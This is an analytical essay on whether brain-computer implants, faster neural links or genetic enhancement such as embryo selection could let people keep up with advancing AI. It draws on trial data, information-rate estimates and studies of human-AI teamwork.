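Speech implants have improved more noticeably. The table draws on *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of the field; IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese technology report on Neuralink's speech trial; and Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

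| What people did | Participants | Words per minute | Word errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% | *Brain-to-Language Decoding* |
| Attempted speech, 2024 (T15) | 1 | 32 | 2.5% | *Brain-to-Language Decoding* |
| Speech at home, 2026 (T15) | 1 | 56 in daily use | 0.8% on prompted sentences | Card and colleagues |
| Attempted speech by a locked-in person, 2026 | 1 | – | 22% with a 50-word vocabulary | *Brain-to-Language Decoding* |
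| Neuralink's speech implant, 2026 | 1 | 75 | 5.8% | IT之家 |
| Typing by attempted finger movements | 2 | 22 for the faster user | 1.6% | Scientific American |

From 2023 to 2026 the top speed in the table rose by about a fifth, while the error rate at that speed fell by three-quarters. Speed has a natural limit, since a decoder of attempted speech can't produce words faster than the person attempts to say them.

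T15's results are the strongest evidence that an implant can be useful every day. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. It let him communicate more than eight times as fast as his previous options, a head-controlled mouse (6.3 words a minute) and expert interpreters (6.8). His carers took about 20 minutes to set it up each day, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours without further help.

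The speed and accuracy in his row come from different conditions. Accuracy exceeded 99 per cent when he voiced prompted sentences at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which he found less tiring, he reached 50 words a minute with 96.5 per cent accuracy. In daily use, the system got 53 per cent of his sentences completely right the first time. He corrected another 13 per cent and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct.

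The locked-in participant, who had been unable to speak for years and depended on a ventilator, did far worse. With an unrestricted vocabulary, even the best result had 48 per cent of words wrong. T15 could still make some sound, so his results may not apply to the people who need a speech implant most.

Neuralink's 75 words a minute is the fastest speed in the table, and the participant reached it in the first week. The company released the figures on social media and at a conference, but IT之家 noted that it did not say what kind of task the participant was doing or how stable the results were. The company plans to enrol about six people in the trial, whose main purpose is to count adverse events over the first 12 months.

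A company announcement (Paradromics, 2026) describes a Michigan woman in her sixties who received the company's fully implanted wireless device in June. By September she was choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone. The company highlighted two sentences that came out exactly as she intended, too few to estimate an error rate. It also found distinct patterns for attempted speech and imagined speech, in which a person forms words internally without trying to say them.

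In a Neuralink demonstration in autumn 2026, a participant used imagined speech to give commands to Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company. This could be quicker and less tiring than attempting each word aloud. But the implant only reads brain activity, so it makes the AI more convenient to use while the AI's thinking still happens outside the brain. A demonstration also gives little idea of how often the system mistakes a passing thought for a command.

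Other companies accept weaker signals in exchange for less invasive surgery. Synchron threads its device, the Stentrode, through a vein in the neck to a blood vessel next to the motor cortex. GAO describes a man with ALS who used an implant of this type in 2025 to send a text message, play music, feed his dog, turn on lights and start a robot vacuum cleaner. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface. More than 100 people have had the film placed temporarily during surgery, according to BCI Intel's *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (2026). Those recordings provide little evidence of how well the film would work after several years.

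In March 2026 China approved NEO, the first implant of this kind to reach the market, for people with spinal injuries in the neck. Made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, it detects when the user intends to move their hand and inflates a glove that closes the fingers. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026) reports that after 12 months, 81.3 per cent of trial participants had significantly better arm and hand function even without the glove. Some of that gain may have come from a year of practice, so a fair test would compare them with similar patients who trained just as hard without an implant. Whatever the cause, these patients recovered movement they had lost, which is not evidence that implants can augment normal abilities.

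No published trial appears to have shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning. The best evidence is indirect. GAO reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed 11 experts across the three technologies it covered, and concluded in April 2026 that only people with medical needs were using neural implants. If so, nobody can have run such a trial on healthy people. GAO was not searching specifically for tests of reasoning, so it could have missed a small or obscure study. But the trials above all measured movement, communication or safety, and none aimed to improve thinking.

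### How many people have one?

Counts of brain implants vary depending on which devices they include. The figure of 200,000 includes anyone with a stimulator. GAO found that, by September 2024, fewer than 70 people worldwide had used an implant that reads and decodes brain signals.

China alone has since added more people than that. In November 2026 Hong Bo, chief scientist at the Lingang Laboratory in Shanghai, estimated that about 120 people in China had kept an implant for more than a month. According to 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026), which reported his estimate, 42 of them have an implant from the company StairMed, with electrodes inside the brain. Another 40 or more have Beinao-1, which sits outside the brain's protective membrane.

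Neuralink had reached 26 participants by June 2026, according to a social media post reported in Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026). BCI Intel lists 10 for Synchron. With Paradromics' first participant, the newer counts add up to 157. University programmes account for most of the rest. GAO's 70 covers nearly everyone who had an implant before late 2024 and includes some of the same people, so the total can't be much above 227, the sum of the two figures, unless the newer counts are badly out of date. About 200 is a reasonable estimate.

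That is nearly three times the 2024 figure, or about 60 per cent growth a year. Investment is rising faster. Chinese companies in the field raised 9.5 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) by mid-September 2026, almost four times the total for all of 2025. The money should pay for larger trials, but it can't shorten the time it takes to learn whether an implant still works after ten years.

### What would have to happen before healthy people could have one?

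Before a company can sell an implant to healthy people, it must show that the device is safe enough for someone with no illness to treat. In the US, the company usually starts with a small feasibility study, which requires an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) so that doctors can use an unapproved device. A larger "pivotal" trial then tests whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and the FDA decides whether to approve the device. In June, Alexander (2026) reported in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the most advanced companies were moving from feasibility studies to pivotal trials.

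Neuralink took about seven and a half years to reach its first patient. Wikipedia's *Neuralink* dates the company's founding to June 2016, and its first human implant came in January 2024. At that pace, a company founded now would implant its first patient in mid-2034. Newcomers may be quicker because they can copy what worked and hire people who have done it before. But on the estimates in the previous section, superintelligence has a better than even chance of arriving first. Any implant that matters before then will probably come from a company that already has patients.

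If such a company starts a pivotal trial in 2027, takes two years to enrol and follow the participants, and waits another year for a decision, it could start selling to patients around 2030. Some devices may reach patients sooner, since the makers of Beinao-1 in China plan to apply for approval in 2027.

Selling to healthy people would be harder. The FDA weighs benefits against risks, and a healthy person who can already type gains much less from the operation than a paralysed person who regains the ability to communicate. GAO notes that some ethicists consider such a judgement too subjective for the FDA's existing process. Once the FDA approves a device for patients, though, US doctors can generally use it for other purposes, so a few healthy people might find a willing surgeon without any new rules. The early 2030s would be an optimistic date for that, and the device would most likely control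 a cursor or decode speech.

There is little safety evidence by the standards of elective surgery. Tu found that studies are small, sometimes include the same people and often lack complete long-term follow-up, and concluded that no type of implant should count as generally safe. Blackwell reports that Synchron saw no safety events in six patients over 12 months, but six patients are too few to rule out even a high risk. If the true risk of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. With six people, that chance is still 5 per cent when the risk is about 39 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below one in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 people with no events, or 15 times as many as have implants now.

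The devices' lifespan is just as uncertain. More than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each of T15's arrays still detected spikes after 19 months, much better than in Neuralink's first two participants. Another person with ALS used an implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures, according to the review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*. A healthy 30-year-old might want an implant to work for 50 years, and replacing it every decade would mean several more operations, each with risks. T15's device also relies on wires through the skin and a cart of computers, which few healthy people would accept. Newer implants such as Paradromics' transmit wirelessly.

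Surgical capacity would become a problem if demand grew quickly. Surgeons completed 14 commercial NEO implantations between 13 July and 5 December 2026, about one every ten days. More than 20 Chinese hospitals have opened clinics or wards for brain-computer interfaces, and companies are building surgical robots, so the rate should rise a lot. But hospitals would also need staff to calibrate the devices, treat infections and replace implants that fail.

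### How the forecasts have turned out

In 2023 Neuralink told investors it planned 11 implants in 2024 and 27 in 2025. It carried out 3 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, which is half of its two-year target. It planned 79 for 2026, but having 26 participants in June implies only about seven new implants in the first half of the year. To meet its 2027 target of 499, Neuralink would have to implant more people in one year than have received decoding implants from all companies and universities so far.

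Musk's forecasts are much bolder. In 2024 he said Neuralink would exceed the world record "by orders of magnitude in the years to come", as quoted in Popular Science. He has also guessed that by 2030 more than a million humans will be augmented, with links faster than one megabit per second.

Musk's figure of a million people is about 5,000 times the number who have decoding implants now. If that number keeps growing at 60 per cent a year, it will reach about 1,300 by the end of 2030 and a million in the mid-2040s. Even if it tripled every year, it would reach only about 16,000 by the end of 2030. To reach a million by then, surgeons would have to perform some 250,000 operations a year, more than the total number of people who have ever received a brain stimulator.

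The forecast for speed is even further from the trend. Cursor control would have to become about 18 times faster every year to get from 10 bits per second to a million by the end of 2030, but it has grown by about 12 per cent a year since 2017. Speech looks a little better, at no more than 21 bits per second. This assumes 75 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000, with each word carrying at most log₂125,000, or about 17 bits. The forecast is nearly 50,000 times that maximum, and the true rate is lower because words are partly predictable.

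Hardware could improve much faster than people's use of it. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second for its implant, but this device benchmark does not show a person communicating at that speed. Even a megabit recorded from the brain would be mostly raw signal unless it contained a megabit of information the person meant to send. A link that fast would not necessarily help anyone think.

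Musk's guesses are not a fair measure of the whole field. A decade ago, a speech implant that people could use at home all day was a distant hope, and T15 now has one. But forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress in the past two years, while Neuralink has overestimated how quickly it could implant people in its own trials. In judging whether implants will matter before superintelligence, the companies' dates are therefore best read as the earliest plausible ones. The first products will probably help patients communicate and move.

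## Would a faster link to the brain let people keep up with AI?

A faster link might help people work with AI somewhat more quickly, but it probably wouldn't let them keep up with an AI that continues to improve. People seem to think only about as fast as they speak and type, so most of the delay would remain. This is a problem for Elon Musk's long-term case for Neuralink, that people need a fast connection to the brain to live in symbiosis with AI.

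Musk set out the argument in an interview with Sam Altman, who wrote his own essay on merging with machines a year later. In *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016), it has roughly four steps:

1. People already extend themselves with email, phones, computers and applications. Musk calls this a "digital tertiary self", a third layer on top of the instinctive limbic system and the thinking cortex.
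2. The connection between the cortex and this third layer is far too slow.
3. An implant could make the connection much faster.
4. With a fast enough connection, a person and their AI would act as one. If everyone who wanted this could have it, nobody would need to fear an AI in the hands of a dictator, because "we are the AI, collectively".

Musk returned to the subject in a 2024 episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, with more emphasis on output. He said that for an AI that communicates at terabits per second, talking to a person would be like talking to a tree. He thought implants could raise the rate at which people communicate by three to six orders of magnitude, and that this would help align AI with the collective will of humanity.

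Few people would dispute the first step. The second is true if the comparison is with a computer, but a slow connection holds people back only if they have more to send than it can carry.

### How much does a person have to send?

Someone giving a talk in English speaks at about 160 words a minute. At six characters a word, including the space, that is 16 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so speech conveys about 16 bits a second.

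Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, do the same calculation with five characters per word and get 13. The two Caltech neuroscientists gathered measurements from nearly a century of research and concluded that people act on about 10 bits per second in almost any task. They count how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the result. For example, hitting a key slightly harder adds no bits because it types the same letter.

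| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Expert typing | 2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's Cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Range from earlier research | 28–45 |

Blindfolded speedcubing separates taking information in from acting on it. The competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds, he spent about 5.5 seconds looking at the cube and 7.3 solving it. If his hands had been the bottleneck, looking should have taken far less time than solving. Meister draws the same conclusion about speech in The Transmitter's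 *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, where he says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck.

The senses take in information much faster than people act. Zheng and Meister estimate that each cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion for the 6 million cones in one eye. They round this to a billion, which is 100 million times the rate at which people act. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, consider estimates like these accurate only to about a factor of ten, but an error of that size would not close the gap.

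Critics mostly object to what the figure of 10 bits per second leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. For conscious tasks and memories, though, he found the argument "pretty airtight".

Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics, who has a commercial interest in fast implants, calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. He assumes 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, measured ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂10 × 10. This figure overstates how much people choose, because joints move together and one position largely predicts the next. It also weakens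 the bandwidth argument, because if the body can express far more than the mind produces, the body isn't what slows people down. Angle acknowledges this.

Estimates for speech vary too. A study of 17 languages estimated that they all convey about 39 bits per second, three times Zheng and Meister's figure of 13. Much of the difference comes from what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives 39 as a measure of speech sounds and also cites another team's estimate of 13 for words.

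*On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) estimates that speech in English audiobooks carries about 28 bits per second, using a small language model to predict the sounds one word at a time. Simpler software gave higher figures. The training recordings contain 9.4 million words in 960 hours, or 163 words a minute, so speaking speed doesn't explain why the estimate is higher than 16 bits per second. The paper's lowest figure, about 25, came from a much larger language model that predicted the written text, and is equivalent to about 1.5 bits per character instead of one. All these figures measure the information in the wording. The message itself may contain less, since there are many ways to say the same thing.

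Conscious human activity probably runs at between 5 and 50 bits per second. Estimates therefore differ by a factor of ten at most, while Musk hopes to raise output by a factor of 1,000 to 1 million, from the 16 bits per second of speech to between 16,000 and 16 million.

All of these measurements depend on behaviour, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the outside world. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question, though he doubts that such a stream could be orders of magnitude faster, because the brain evolved to control a body that moves at a certain speed. Zheng and Meister think the feeling of having a much richer inner life is mistaken, and call it "the Musk illusion". In the next second a person could think or do any of about a thousand things, and because all of them are available, they feel as if they were happening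 at once, but people do them one at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all in parallel would have a huge advantage.

This is a plausible explanation of the feeling, but it isn't a measurement of what goes on inside the mind. The cube and card tasks also test memorising, which could be slower than thinking. Still, anyone who wants to spend money on a megabit connection needs evidence that people have megabits to send, and so far there is none. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister said that Musk would communicate no faster through an implant than by telephone.

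People also leave most of their existing capacity to communicate unused. They speak about 16,000 words a day on average, which they could say in 100 minutes. Part of the reason is that other people can't listen all day. But anyone with a microphone can now talk to a chatbot for 16 hours straight, and the usual difficulty is knowing what to ask for.

A faster link would probably still help somewhat. Suppose a person who works with AI spends 20 per cent of the day typing or dictating, and an implant makes this four times as fast. The same work then takes 0.8 + 0.2/4, or 0.85, of the time, so the person works about 1.18 times as fast. An infinitely fast implant would raise this to 1.25 times. Most employers would welcome a 25 per cent improvement, but it would happen only once, while the AI improves every few months.

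### Bostrom's objections and the best replies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would make healthy people much smarter, even if the surgery became safe. The eyes already send nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, and a large part of the brain specialises in extracting meaning from them. More data would do little for thinking or learning unless the rest of the brain could process it faster. Speeding up that processing would mean replacing nearly the whole brain, which Bostrom thought amounted to building AGI.

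Musk can accept most of this, since he worries more about output than input. But people can't direct an AI well unless they understand what it has done. Xie and Alanwar give the average reading speed for non-fiction as 238 words a minute, and chatbots already write faster than that. If people's output became a thousand times faster while their understanding stayed the same, they could give many more instructions but wouldn't have time to read the work they were giving instructions about.

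A second difficulty is that each person's brain develops its own patterns for representing ideas over a lifetime. Two computers can exchange a document because both store it in the same format, and people can exchange ideas because language gives them shared words for things they represent differently. Copying a thought directly would require translating one brain's patterns into another's, which Bostrom expected to be about as hard as building a human-level AI.

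The evidence is mixed on whether different people's brains organise meaning in the same way. Xie and Alanwar describe an experiment that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else meant the same thing they did. But when speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story, their brain activity fitted a single conceptual space. If brains organise meaning in partly similar ways, a decoder for concepts might not need to be trained from scratch for every new user. This would help more with reading concepts from the brain than with writing them to it.

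Bostrom also objects that people can get most of the same benefits from a device outside the skull, which is much easier to upgrade. Zheng and Meister extend this argument even to paralysed patients, most of whom can hear and speak, so they can dictate text or steer a robotic exoskeleton with a few voice commands.

Implants compete mostly with screens, microphones and keyboards. Headsets that try to pick up brain signals without surgery do far worse than these ordinary devices. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second for an ordinary mouse and always below 0.5 for the Brainfingers headband. A fast brain link may therefore require surgery, and a healthy person who wants one has to decide whether it would improve on a mouse enough to justify the operation.

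Angle replies that people want more than task performance. Nobody who can see would permanently swap their sight for a spoken description, and reading about the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for being there. He is right, and this is a good reason to keep working on implants for blind and paralysed people. But his point has little to do with keeping up with AI, which depends on what people can get done.

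He makes a better point about hardware. An implant may have to record a huge amount of brain activity to recover 10 bits per second reliably, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. More electrodes can therefore be worth having for accuracy alone, even if they don't make anyone think faster.

Three other replies deserve more weight, because they suggest uses that a phone can't easily copy.

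Implants could provide new senses. In 2013 the neuroscientists Eric Thomson, Rafael Carra and Miguel Nicolelis reported that rats had learned to find sources of infrared light through electrodes in the part of the brain that handles touch. Adult brains can evidently use an unfamiliar signal. But a person could get much the same information from an infrared camera and a screen, so a new sense would need to provide something that people can't take in through their existing senses.

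Another reply is direct access to concepts. Angle suggests that between the brain areas that handle raw sensation and those that make decisions, there may be compact representations that an implant could write to, producing a rich experience from relatively little data. If something similar worked for knowledge, people might learn faster than they can read, which would answer Bostrom's point about understanding. Jiang leaves this open for facts and abstract ideas but is sceptical about physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on the particular hands, muscles and ears that developed it, so copying the brain activity into somebody with different hands wouldn't produce a pianist. Direct access to concepts would be the most valuable of the replies if it worked, but it is also the most speculative, because nobody has yet written even a simple fact into a human brain.

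The third is that an implant could read intentions people never put into words. It might detect that a user is paying attention to something, is about to reach for an object, or has noticed a mistake. An AI could use these signals to guess what the person wants without being told. Jiang expects real but limited gains from this, because the brain prepares many words and actions that the person then drops. The user still has to confirm which ones they mean, and confirming takes up more of the time as the decoder picks up more candidates.

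Prediction also reduces the need for bandwidth. Twenty yes-or-no answers, or 20 bits, are enough to pick one option out of about a million. If an AI can predict someone's choices well enough to include the right option among those million, the person can select it with a couple of seconds of speech. Better AI therefore makes a slow link less of a handicap for getting things done. But the AI has written all the options, and the person's 20 bits are a small part of the result.

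### What does a person add to a strong AI?

Even a perfect link would help only if the person could contribute something the AI lacked. Chess provides the longest record of how the human contribution changes as machines improve.

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a computer during the game. He hoped the combination would raise the standard of play and eliminate blunders. For some years it seemed to work. In 2005 the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel won two games and drew a third over many months against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer. That same year two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. They were better than the grandmasters at deciding which program to trust and what to have it analyze.

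The advantage didn't last, because chess programs became so strong that a person who overrules one is now usually making a mistake. The best correspondence players, who are allowed to use computers and can take days over a move, may still add a little, but it's hard to tell because nearly all games between top players are draws.

At some point human ideas stopped being useful to the computer, though people always had enough bandwidth to share them. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so choosing one takes log₂35, or about five bits, and Nickel had months to send a few dozen moves.

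Controlled studies show a similar pattern outside chess. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Combinations did relatively well at creating content and badly at making decisions. Most of these experiments used AI far weaker than current systems, and many gave people little chance to learn when to rely on it, so the size of the average effect may be out of date. The pattern is still a reason to doubt that people can keep up by working with AI, because AI is now better than people at more and more tasks.

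In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored about the same as doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial used only a handful of cases, and the researchers had carefully written the instructions GPT-4 received when it worked alone. Still, the doctors with GPT-4 had a better source of answers and gained almost nothing from it. Perhaps they asked the wrong questions or didn't believe the replies, and an implant that delivered the same answers faster would not have solved either problem.

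The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, shows what a very able person can still add to an AI's work. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line a second without sleeping would need more than six months to finish it. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

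Alpöge contributed early on, by judging which direction to take. Such advice can be very valuable and still fit into a few sentences, so he probably didn't need a faster way to express it. Near the end he would have needed to understand the mathematics faster, and a better output channel doesn't help with that. There is no way to know how Claude would have done without him, and one case isn't enough to show what people add in general. But it resembles the history of chess, where people remained useful for choosing a direction after they had stopped being useful for calculation, and eventually lost that role too.

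That leaves deciding what the AI should be for. People don't need to be better than an AI at anything to have preferences about their own future, and Musk's argument depends on this. In 2016 he said that the cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, yet the two get along, and that he had never met anyone who wanted to be rid of either. He hopes people can have the same kind of relationship with AI.

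### Would merging keep AI under human control?

The comparison with the limbic system is limited because the cortex and limbic system evolved together in one body, and both need that body to survive. An AI connected to a person's brain does not depend on the person in this way. A fast connection lets the two exchange information, but their goals and abilities determine which one prevails.

If an AI already tries to do what people want, they can usually tell it in ordinary language. Even a link a million times faster wouldn't make an AI start trying to do what people want, and it would give that AI a direct route into their brains, at least if the implant could write as well as read.

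Defenders of merging can argue that a faster link could help an AI that is willing to do what people want but unsure what that is, because it would give the AI more information about their reactions. This is probably the most useful version of Musk's idea. It fits the approach of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should be uncertain about human preferences and learn them from what people do. The implant would then be one more source of evidence for an AI already designed to care about those preferences, so it could improve a solution to the control problem but couldn't replace one.

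Russell is unimpressed by merging as a way to stay safe. In the same book he remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere. Engineers choose how to build AI, he argues, so they should build machines that don't force this on anyone. Musk would answer that he can't make that choice for everybody. He told Altman that he was predicting this, not advocating it, and that merging was the best alternative he could think of. This is reasonable if nothing will stop companies from building dangerous AI. But in that case merging has to be ready in time and, by Musk's own account, open to anyone who wants it. Only about 200 people have an implant that decodes brain signals.

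In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether a person would survive gradually replacing parts of their brain with chips until little of the original was left. Nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness. If they can't, someone who kept upgrading could lose their inner life bit by bit while still behaving normally. Even if they can, the result might be a different person.

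Many who favour merging reply that a person is a pattern of information, much like a program, and survives as long as the pattern continues. Gradual change seems harmless on this view, since people's brains already change throughout life. Schneider objects that a pattern can exist in two places at once. If a computer ran an exact copy of someone who was still alive, there would be two beings with the same memories, and they couldn't both be that one person.

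Her objection does not apply to an implant that types messages, because the implant leaves the brain as it was. It becomes serious for the kind of merging that might keep pace with superintelligence, in which machines do most of the thinking. A small addition to the brain leaves the person intact but still slow. A large enough addition could make the combined system as fast as any AI, but the human part would then contribute about as much as the chess player who approves the computer's moves.

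## Are there quicker ways than an implant to make people smarter?

No known method is both quicker than an implant and able to make people far smarter. A pill can act on an adult within an hour, but the best candidates might add only a few IQ points. Genetic methods could eventually add 50 points or more, but only to people who haven't been born yet. Treatments that alter the adult brain directly would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but researchers don't yet know how to make one work.

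Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115.

### Choosing among embryos

Parents can already buy embryo selection. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and a laboratory reads their DNA. Software then calculates a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the tiny effects of thousands or millions of genetic variants. The parents use the scores to decide which embryo to implant. Live Science (2026) names four companies that offer this: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus.

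Shulman and Bostrom worked out how much selection could achieve in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). A couple's embryos differ for the same reason brothers and sisters do, because each gets a random half of each parent's genes. If a couple has n embryos and picks the one with the highest predicted IQ, the expected gain over an embryo picked at random is

gain = i(n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the embryos, and i(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n random draws lies above the average. For ten embryos, i is about 1.54. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, reports that Shulman and Bostrom set σ at 7.5 points, near the bottom of the plausible range of 7 to 11. That gives 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

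Their figure assumes that the clinic can predict the genetic differences perfectly. A real score explains only a share, R², of the variation in IQ, and about half of the genetic variation in a population lies between siblings, so σ is roughly 15 × √(R²/2). Nucleus says its 2026 model explains about 19 per cent, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. That makes σ about 4.6 points and the gain from ten embryos about 7.1 points, close to the company's figure of 7.2.

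| Accuracy of the score | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, about the level for IQ in 2022 | 2.8 points | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 19%, Nucleus in 2026 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| Perfect, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Better scores have therefore roughly doubled the gain since 2022, while extra embryos help less and less. Few couples get even ten.

The relevant figure is 7.2 points, because without selection a couple would get an average embryo. Nucleus also gives a figure of 14.3 points, which is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos.

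Even that may be too high. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a sceptic of the industry, calculates that choosing among ten embryos with the best possible score of this kind would gain about 6 points. Part of the disagreement may be about how to treat noisy tests. Much of the data comes from a test that takes only a few minutes, and a score will seem less accurate if the test measures ability badly. For another commercial score, correcting for this raised the correlation among siblings from about 0.36 to 0.46, which increases the gain from 5.8 points to 7.4 on the formula above. A fair estimate for a couple of European ancestry with ten embryos is between five and seven points. The scores predict less well for most other groups.

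The IQ gains from embryo selection are estimated by calculation, since nobody has followed selected children to adulthood and tested them. In September 2026 a US advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's conclusion is compatible with an average gain, because a score this weak will often rank the wrong embryo first but still be better than choosing at random. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already advised clinics against offering polygenic screening, and *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided.

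A gain of seven points would make very high scores more common, though it wouldn't turn an average child into a genius. Among 10,000 children with an average IQ of 100, about 14 would be expected to score above 145. If selection raised the average to 107 without changing the spread, that number would rise to about 57.

These children would still have to grow up. One conceived in early 2027 would turn 15 in 2042 and 20 in 2047. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* notes that in 2021 Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score, and even that child won't turn 20 until about 2040. The estimates given earlier put the chance of superintelligence arriving by then at about 80 per cent.

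### Larger genetic changes

Selection would be much more powerful if several generations fit into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom described a way to do this, called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and repeat. Each cycle might take six months or less. If every cycle added seven points, five cycles would add 35 points in two and a half years, though the real total would be lower because selection would use up the variation. Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that the children would be less closely related to the people raising them, which could put parents off.

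The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of AI, first described the technique in 2009. Its *New Paper* (2013) suggested that the technique might be the only form of intelligence amplification, apart from brain emulation, with effects large enough to change how the arrival of AGI goes.

Benson-Tilsen, the campaigner for genetic enhancement, has written an overview of methods for greatly increasing intelligence. His goal is many people seven standard deviations above average, a level he estimates about one person in a trillion would reach. He ranks the methods in a table of numbers that he says are made up. His favourite is germline engineering, which changes the genes a child starts life with.

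One version would repeatedly put cells in a dish through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm, and keep the best results each time. Benson-Tilsen calculates that this could produce a genome ten standard deviations above average on a polygenic score in a few months, for about $100,000. A score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ correlates with IQ at √0.12, or about 0.35. He rounds this down to a third, so ten standard deviations on the score correspond to 3.3 on IQ, or 50 points.

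The arithmetic is correct, but it applies the score far outside the range of the people researchers used to build it. Nobody alive has a genome close to ten standard deviations from the average, and variants that help separately may not keep adding up when a person has nearly all of them. On this evidence, a gain of 20 points is much more plausible than a gain of 50.

The main technical obstacle is the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes a cell uses. Eggs and sperm acquire the right marks as they develop in the body. A cell grown in a dish could have an excellent genome and still fail to become a healthy baby if its marks are wrong.

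*Iterated embryo selection* reports a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. The first baby from several rounds of selection would probably come later, and if it were born in 2036, it would not turn 20 until 2056. Public opinion could delay the technique further, since surveys have found only 13 to 28 per cent approval for testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that IVF had similarly low approval before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and became much more popular afterwards.

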